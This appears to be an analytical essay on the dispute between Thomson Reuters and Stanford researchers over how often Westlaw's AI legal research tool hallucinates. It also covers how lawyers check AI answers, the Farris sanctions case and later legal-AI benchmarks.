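Dahn's claim that users can quickly find errors is only partly convincing. He pointed to the references in the answer and to tools such as KeyCite and statute annotations. KeyCite helps when an answer cites and relies on an overruled case. It cannot show that the AI has misread a case that is still good law, and misreading was the AI's most common problem. To find a misreading, the lawyer has to open the case and read the relevant part. This would expose many errors, but Dahn gave no figures for how long it takes or how often lawyers succeed.

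### Do the questions explain the gap?

If AI-Assisted Research answered 90% of ordinary questions accurately, those questions could make up at most 47% of the test, or about 94 of the 202 questions, given its 42% overall accuracy. This limit assumes that the tool got every unusual question wrong, since 90% of 47% is 42%. If it got some of them right, the share of ordinary questions must be lower. Chance could move the limit by a few percentage points.

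The tool accurately answered 18 of the false-premise and factual recall questions, the two groups that look least like everyday legal research. Its other 67 accurate answers came from the 150 questions in the two larger groups. If the tool answered 90% of ordinary questions accurately, those 67 answers would account for about 74 ordinary questions. The remaining 76 would all have to be questions that customers rarely ask, and the tool would have to have failed every one.

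That is hard to believe of these two groups. The researchers call general legal research the "paradigmatic use case" for such tools, and lawyers need to know the law in their own jurisdiction.

Still, some questions in the larger groups resembled kinds that the company had listed as unsupported at launch. A generous test of Dahn's explanation would therefore also exclude the 20 questions about how one case treated another and the 10 about local court rules, some of which concern deadlines. Excluding these along with the false-premise and factual recall questions leaves 120 questions. AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 64 of them (53%) and hallucinated on 48 (40%).

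The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap, perhaps 11 of the 48 percentage points, but it does not explain why Lexis+ AI was accurate on 70% of the same 120 questions. The results on the 20 questions about well-established legal rules, such as the fair use factors, are especially hard to reconcile with Dahn's explanation. AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on nine, GPT-4 on one and Lexis+ AI on none.

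Customers' questions might also differ from the researchers' questions in the same category. In advice on testing legal AI published by Thomson Reuters (2025), Dahn and Dasha Herrmannova, a scientist at the company, wrote that simple questions with clear-cut answers don't represent most use of AI in Westlaw. But if customers mostly ask harder questions than "What are the four fair use factors?", one would expect more errors in ordinary use, which makes the 90% figure more puzzling.

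The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, because lawyers most need research on difficult points and because the researchers wanted to test whether RAG had solved hallucination, as vendors suggested. They did not claim that a third of the answers lawyers receive are hallucinated. The study is good evidence that RAG had not solved hallucination, but much weaker evidence of the error rate in a typical law office, because only the vendors know what customers ask.

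### Do the grades explain it?

The two accuracy figures also measure different things. The Stanford study counted a refusal or a missing citation as a failure in its 42% figure, and Dahn did not say how his testers counted them. If all these incomplete answers counted as successes, AI-Assisted Research would score 67%, which still leaves an error rate of 33%, compared with Dahn's roughly 10%.

Some of the remaining difference probably comes from what each side counted as an error. In a written interview, Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), the company said that it looked at the overall helpfulness of an answer and the potential harm of any inaccuracy, and that errors "frequently appear alongside the right answer". It used the word "hallucination" only for fabrications, which it said were rare. The Stanford graders would count a long answer with the right conclusion and one wrong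 aside as a hallucination. The company's graders might have passed it, but the company did not say in the interview what would make an answer fail.

If the eight incomplete answers count as successes, AI-Assisted Research gave 72 good answers to the 120 questions in the generous test. It would need 108 to reach 90%, so the company's lawyers would have to pass 36 of the 48 hallucinated answers, or three in four.

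The researchers printed ten examples of hallucinations from AI-Assisted Research, and by their account four state the direct opposite of what a court held. They presumably picked clear examples, so the others may be milder on average. But it would be surprising if three-quarters of all hallucinations were minor enough for a lawyer to call the answer accurate.

The most likely explanation is that the questions and the grading both mattered, and that the 90% figure was also a generous estimate of how often a lawyer would get an answer free of false statements. Anyone with the company's grading rules could check much of this, because the Stanford team has released the questions, answers and grades for about half of its test set. It held back the rest so developers could not train their systems on it.

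### The missing test data

Dahn's post did not include the tests. When Artificial Lawyer asked whether Thomson Reuters would publish them, the company said it was committed to transparency and was exploring a consortium on benchmarks, but it did not promise to publish anything.

Dahn and Herrmannova's 2025 advice explained some of the method. They wrote that attorneys grading answers to complex questions disagree about 25% of the time, which is a good reason to have a third lawyer decide. They also advised testers to report a margin of error. By their calculation, an error rate of 10% measured on 500 questions means a true rate between 7.4% and 12.6%. This advice is sensible, but in 2024 Dahn gave neither a margin of error nor the exact number of questions. The 2025 post did not include the 2024 results either.

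Thomson Reuters appears never to have published them. Thomson Reuters (2026) did release benchmark scores for its AI model Thomson, but that was a different product. Also in July 2026, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to the dispute in *There is no free benchmark*. They accepted that different questions might explain the gap between 33% and 10%, but wrote that without the company's benchmark "it is impossible to know". Two of them, Ho and Christopher Manning, also co-wrote the Stanford study, so their verdict is not neutral. It is still reasonable, because the calculations above can limit how much the choice of questions explains but can't show what the company's lawyers graded.

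Others supported Dahn's offer of shared benchmarks. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that it was willing to work with others, including Thomson Reuters. Ho wanted companies to take more responsibility for proving their claims, and told the Law360 columnist Steven Lerner that otherwise there could be "a race to the bottom", in which the companies with the most grandiose marketing capture the market. Lambert also supported independent tests, but told Lerner that the Stanford study might have damaged trust in academics who run them.

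Public testing has been slow to follow. Guha and colleagues still found no public benchmark for answering legal research questions. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published a comparison of legal research tools, but neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis had opted in, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), and neither gave a reason.

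## Dahn's argument about harmful errors, and the evidence since

In his reply to the Stanford researchers, Dahn had disputed how often Westlaw's AI was wrong. On August 2, 2024, in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, he turned to a different question: how much damage a wrong answer does to a lawyer who researches properly. Dahn thought the answer was very little, and he argued for it in five steps:

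1. People should say "errors" or "inaccuracies" instead of "hallucinations". The latter often means only fabrications, and customers worry at least as much about a real case that is wrong for the question.
2. Errors come in three types: a wrong reference in a correct answer, a wrong statement in an otherwise correct answer, and an answer that is wrong altogether. A single error rate lumps them together.
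3. The types differ in likely harm. A reader who opens the cited case will notice a wrong reference, and a stray wrong statement often contradicts the rest of the answer. Wholly wrong answers are more dangerous, but Dahn called them "quite rare" in the company's testing.
4. Lawyers should treat an AI answer like a secondary source. A treatise can be "beautifully written, very convincing, and utterly wrong", and lawyers still use treatises because they go on to read the primary law.
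5. Even if only 1% of answers contained errors, lawyers would have to check all of them.

The first step of Dahn's argument is easy to accept, and it doesn't weaken the Stanford results, because the researchers had already counted misread and misused real cases as hallucinations. The rest of his argument depends on how well checking works and how often lawyers do it.

Suppose a tool gives 100 answers and ten contain an error, consistent with the accuracy of about 90% that Dahn had reported. In this example, the split between types of error and the success of checking are invented.

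| Type of error | Errors in 100 answers | Share that checking catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | 6 | 95% | 0.3 |
| Stray wrong statement | 3 | 90% | 0.3 |
| Wholly wrong answer | 1 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Total | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |

A lawyer who checks every answer is left with about one of the ten errors on average, and the single wholly wrong answer accounts for 40% of that risk. A lawyer who checks four answers out of five is left with 2.8 errors, nearly three times as many, and one who checks none is left with all ten.

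### How easy are the errors to catch?

Dahn was right that anyone who reads a case cited for the wrong point can see the problem. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, a public defender said that the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools often cite cases that do not support their answers. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, the defender said, the tool might describe a split among the courts and cite a case, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says". The defender knew this from reading the case. Other interviewees found misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations harder to detect.

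But a lawyer who finds a bad reference does not yet know whether the answer is correct and needs a better citation, or is wrong altogether. Finding out requires more research, so the type of error Dahn considers mildest can take as long to resolve as the type he considers worst.

Dahn's example of a stray wrong statement also favors his argument, because the rest of the answer contradicts the error. The answer gives one rule in its first four paragraphs, a different rule in the fifth and the original rule again in the sixth. When an answer mentions a wrong exception only once, nothing else in it contradicts the error. A lawyer at work also has no model answer to compare with the AI's answer. Even graders who have one can miss errors in material it does not cover, as Dahn and Herrmannova warned in their February 2025 advice on testing, published by Thomson Reuters.

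In 2025 Dahn and Herrmannova also recommended stricter checking than Dahn had in 2024. He had already recommended tools such as KeyCite, but had written that a simple look at the cited sources would often resolve even a wholly wrong answer. He and Herrmannova now called it "incorrect" to assume that verification means checking the cited sources, because they had seen plenty of wrong answers whose sources "simply corroborate the wrong answer". This can happen when every cited case follows a rule that a later court has rejected. They asked lawyers to read the answer, then read the cited material, and then use other research tools to confirm both.

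The comparison with secondary sources is a stronger argument for the duty to check than for Dahn's view of the risk. Many lawyers read the same section of a treatise, so one of them may notice a mistake and tell the publisher. A mistake in an AI answer may have only one reader, because the system writes a new answer each time. Dahn himself noted that the same question can later produce a different and sometimes incorrect answer.

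### Does checking use up the time saved?

*Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, pointed out that any measure of a model's speed has to include the time people spend verifying its output. Dahn had already argued that a tool is still worth using if it shortens research overall or brings up points the lawyer would have missed, and he cited customers who said it "saves hours". Lawyers had to read the primary law before AI existed, so most of the checking is not new work. AI adds the time they spend reading its answer and following its false leads.

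Dahn and Herrmannova proposed measuring how often a researcher reaches the right answer after all three steps, and how long that takes. They compared two imaginary systems. One is 92% accurate at first and 97% accurate after 18 minutes of checking. The other starts at 89% and reaches 99.9% after ten minutes. The second is plainly better, but the example assumes that checking catches about 99% of its errors and only 63% of the first's. They gave no measured figures for any Westlaw product. They also said their argument depended on good citations and links to primary law, and the Stanford researchers had found problems with citations.

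Randomised trials give some idea of the total time, though none of those described here tested Westlaw's AI. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had law students do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, included Vincent AI, a tool that uses RAG and is closer to Westlaw's. Each student did two tasks with Vincent, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two without AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), a University of Michigan law school magazine. The trial had 127 students, and both tools substantially improved their work on four of the six tasks and saved time on nearly all of them, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*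 (2025).

This is good evidence for Dahn's claim that an imperfect tool can make legal work faster without making it worse. It is less useful for deciding how much checking is enough, because a student in an experiment doesn't face a judge or a client.

The way a tool presents its output may also matter. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a trial in debt collection cases, found that an assistant that gave highlights and citations improved both speed and accuracy. It also describes an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. These results favour designs that send lawyers to the source text, as Dahn wanted Westlaw's footnotes to do.

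### Do lawyers check?

Dahn's evidence that attorneys check was their own prediction, before the launch, that they would. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) offers a better reason to expect checking. Courts punish lawyers for false filings, so a lawyer loses more by skipping the check than by doing it.

That does not work on everyone. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), Daniel Ho, the Stanford study's co-author, counted more than 1,700 legal cases involving hallucinated facts, cases or laws. The count is not limited to Westlaw or to professional tools, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers checked properly, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it. Guha and colleagues found that little is known about how legal professionals use these tools beyond a handful of studies and anecdotes.

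Better tools could also weaken the habit of checking. If each check takes ten minutes and catches 90% of errors, a lawyer spends just under two hours checking for each error found when one answer in ten is wrong, and more than 18 hours when one in a hundred is. Dahn's rule that lawyers must check everything at a 1% error rate is sound, since a lawyer can't tell in advance which answer is wrong, but people would find it hardest to follow when errors are that rare.

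Dahn did discuss *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed a brief citing nonexistent cases that ChatGPT had supplied, without checking any of them. He wrote that this "can't be the standard" for judging products like Westlaw, because many valuable research tools would then seem useless. This is a fair defence of a tool's usefulness, but a weaker answer to a question about harm, which depends on what careless users do as well as careful ones.

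### United States v. Farris

In *United States v. Farris*, issued on April 3, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit dealt with a court-appointed lawyer who had carelessly used Thomson Reuters's own AI, CoCounsel, to prepare two briefs. The lawyer was challenging a two-level sentencing increase that John Farris had received for a leadership role in drug trafficking.

The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found that three quotations, one attributed to the commentary to the Sentencing Guidelines and two to earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, did not appear in the sources cited. All three sources were real, but the judges could not find similar wording in any relevant authority.

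The briefs also misrepresented both decisions. According to the main brief, the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court vacated an increase, but because of a counting method that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. The brief quoted the *Anthony* court as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had conceded doing so.

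The lawyer explained that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours and repeated the process for the reply brief. He admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not adequately reviewed and verified the draft. The opinion does not mention either him or the staff member comparing the quotations with their sources.

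The judges did not investigate why CoCounsel had made the errors, and they held the lawyer responsible. But they warned that lawyers need to know how a tool can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited the Stanford study. They denied the lawyer payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris got a new lawyer and had to wait for new briefs.

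Anyone who had opened the two decisions could have found these errors, as Dahn's argument would predict. But a lawyer with 40 years' experience spent six hours on the draft and missed them, so having an easy way to check was not enough. The judges used "hallucinations" for fictitious cases and held that citing real cases did not excuse the lawyer, which supports Dahn's point that fabricated cases are only one kind of error that matters. One case can't show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes, and this one involved a drafting task, not a question put to AI-Assisted Research.

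### The benchmark predictions

Dahn ended his essay by predicting that future benchmarks would show that no legal research product is free of errors and that all require sound research practices. He also predicted that, with those practices, the risk of harm would be small and "no different in magnitude" from the risk with secondary sources or Boolean search.

He wrote that Thomson Reuters was involved in two consortium efforts to build such benchmarks. The company's chief product officer, Wong (2024), identified these in *A Holistic Approach to Advancing Generative AI Solutions* as one from Stanford and one from Litig, a group for legal technology professionals. According to Litig's *AI Benchmarking Initiative* (2024), the aim was to build an open-source benchmark, and more than 40 organisations attended its first workshop in London, the day before Dahn's essay appeared. In October 2025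 Litig instead released a transparency charter, with a template for suppliers to disclose how they test their products. Litig explained that it had been difficult to agree on numerical benchmarks.

Thomson Reuters proposed a consortium with the Stanford researchers in its 2024 reply to their study, but that effort also appears to have produced no published benchmark. In July 2026, Guha and colleagues recommended consortia as one way to test legal AI, but did not mention one with the company.

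Thomson Reuters did take part in an independent test of other skills. In a February 2025 report, Vals AI compared AI tools with lawyers on seven kinds of work. Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four, and it beat the lawyers in all of them, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Vals tested legal research separately that July, without Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis, and published the results in October. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reported that some vendors, which it did not name, had signed up for the research test and then chose not to be included. Wong had not listed legal research among the five areas in which Thomson Reuters was submitting CoCounsel.

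The research test had 210 questions. The three legal tools and ChatGPT scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, while lawyers doing traditional research scored 71%, according to LawNext. The AI tools did worse on questions that covered several states, and lawyers outscored them on about a third of the question types, including some that required distinguishing similar precedents.

Dahn's first prediction therefore held for the four products tested, though it was a safe one. The scores also support the second, because a lawyer can't rely on an unchecked answer from a tool that scores about 80%. The third remains untested, because Vals graded the AI's answers before any lawyer had checked them and did not measure how much harm the errors would have caused. The lawyers' score of 71% helps Dahn's case, since it shows that traditional research also produces many mistakes.

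Before the first Vals test, Wong objected that it would grade only text and ignore the features that help users catch errors. His objection is a good reason to test lawyers using the whole product. Checking Dahn's third prediction requires the same test, and Thomson Reuters could run it on Westlaw and publish the results.

### Deep Research and the Thomson model

In August 2025 Thomson Reuters launched Westlaw Advantage, which it expected to be the last numbered or named version of Westlaw because later improvements would arrive as continuous updates. Its main new feature was Deep Research. Dahn (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Is Changing Legal Research Forever*, explained that AI-Assisted Research had helped lawyers start faster, but that research takes many steps and good researchers change course as they learn. Deep Research does the same using AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry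 out a series of steps. The agents search, review what they find and use Key Numbers, KeyCite, the editors' case tags and statute annotations. They then produce a report with arguments on both sides of the question.

These are largely the tools Dahn had told lawyers to use when checking an AI answer. Giving them to the AI should prevent some wholly wrong answers, such as those based on overruled cases. But it does not give the lawyer an independent check, because an agent that misreads a case can carry the misreading through the whole report. Dahn wrote that the company had reviewed and tested the system with more than 1,200 customers, but he gave no error rate.

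Westlaw Advantage also included tools for checking documents. At the press briefing, Dahn demonstrated one that found seven arguments in a sample motion and suggested responses, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities* (2025). It also compares a brief's legal assertions with its sources and looks for citations that may not exist. If it works well, it could catch errors like those in *Farris*.

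The company has since built its own language model, Thomson. It roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a range of benchmarks, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026). Hron and Jonathan Schwarz, the company's head of AI research, announced the results on July 31, 2026.

The legal research part of that evaluation used 53 questions, according to Thomson Reuters, though Dahn and Herrmannova had suggested about 100 even for a quick sense of direction. It also relied on language models as judges, a method they had found "very unreliable" for long and complex answers. Experts wrote lists of what a good answer must include, which probably made the judging easier. But the factuality score is based on whether claims have accurate citations, so a wrong answer whose sources support it, the kind Dahn and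 Herrmannova had considered most harmful, could still score well.

On August 20, 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) released a new version of CoCounsel Legal with Westlaw Brief Builder, which helps litigators go from research to a first draft of a brief. None of these 2026 announcements credits Dahn with the Thomson model or Brief Builder. The latest dated source for his title is from September 30, 2025, when Artificial Lawyer introduced him as head of product management at Westlaw in a video about Deep Research.
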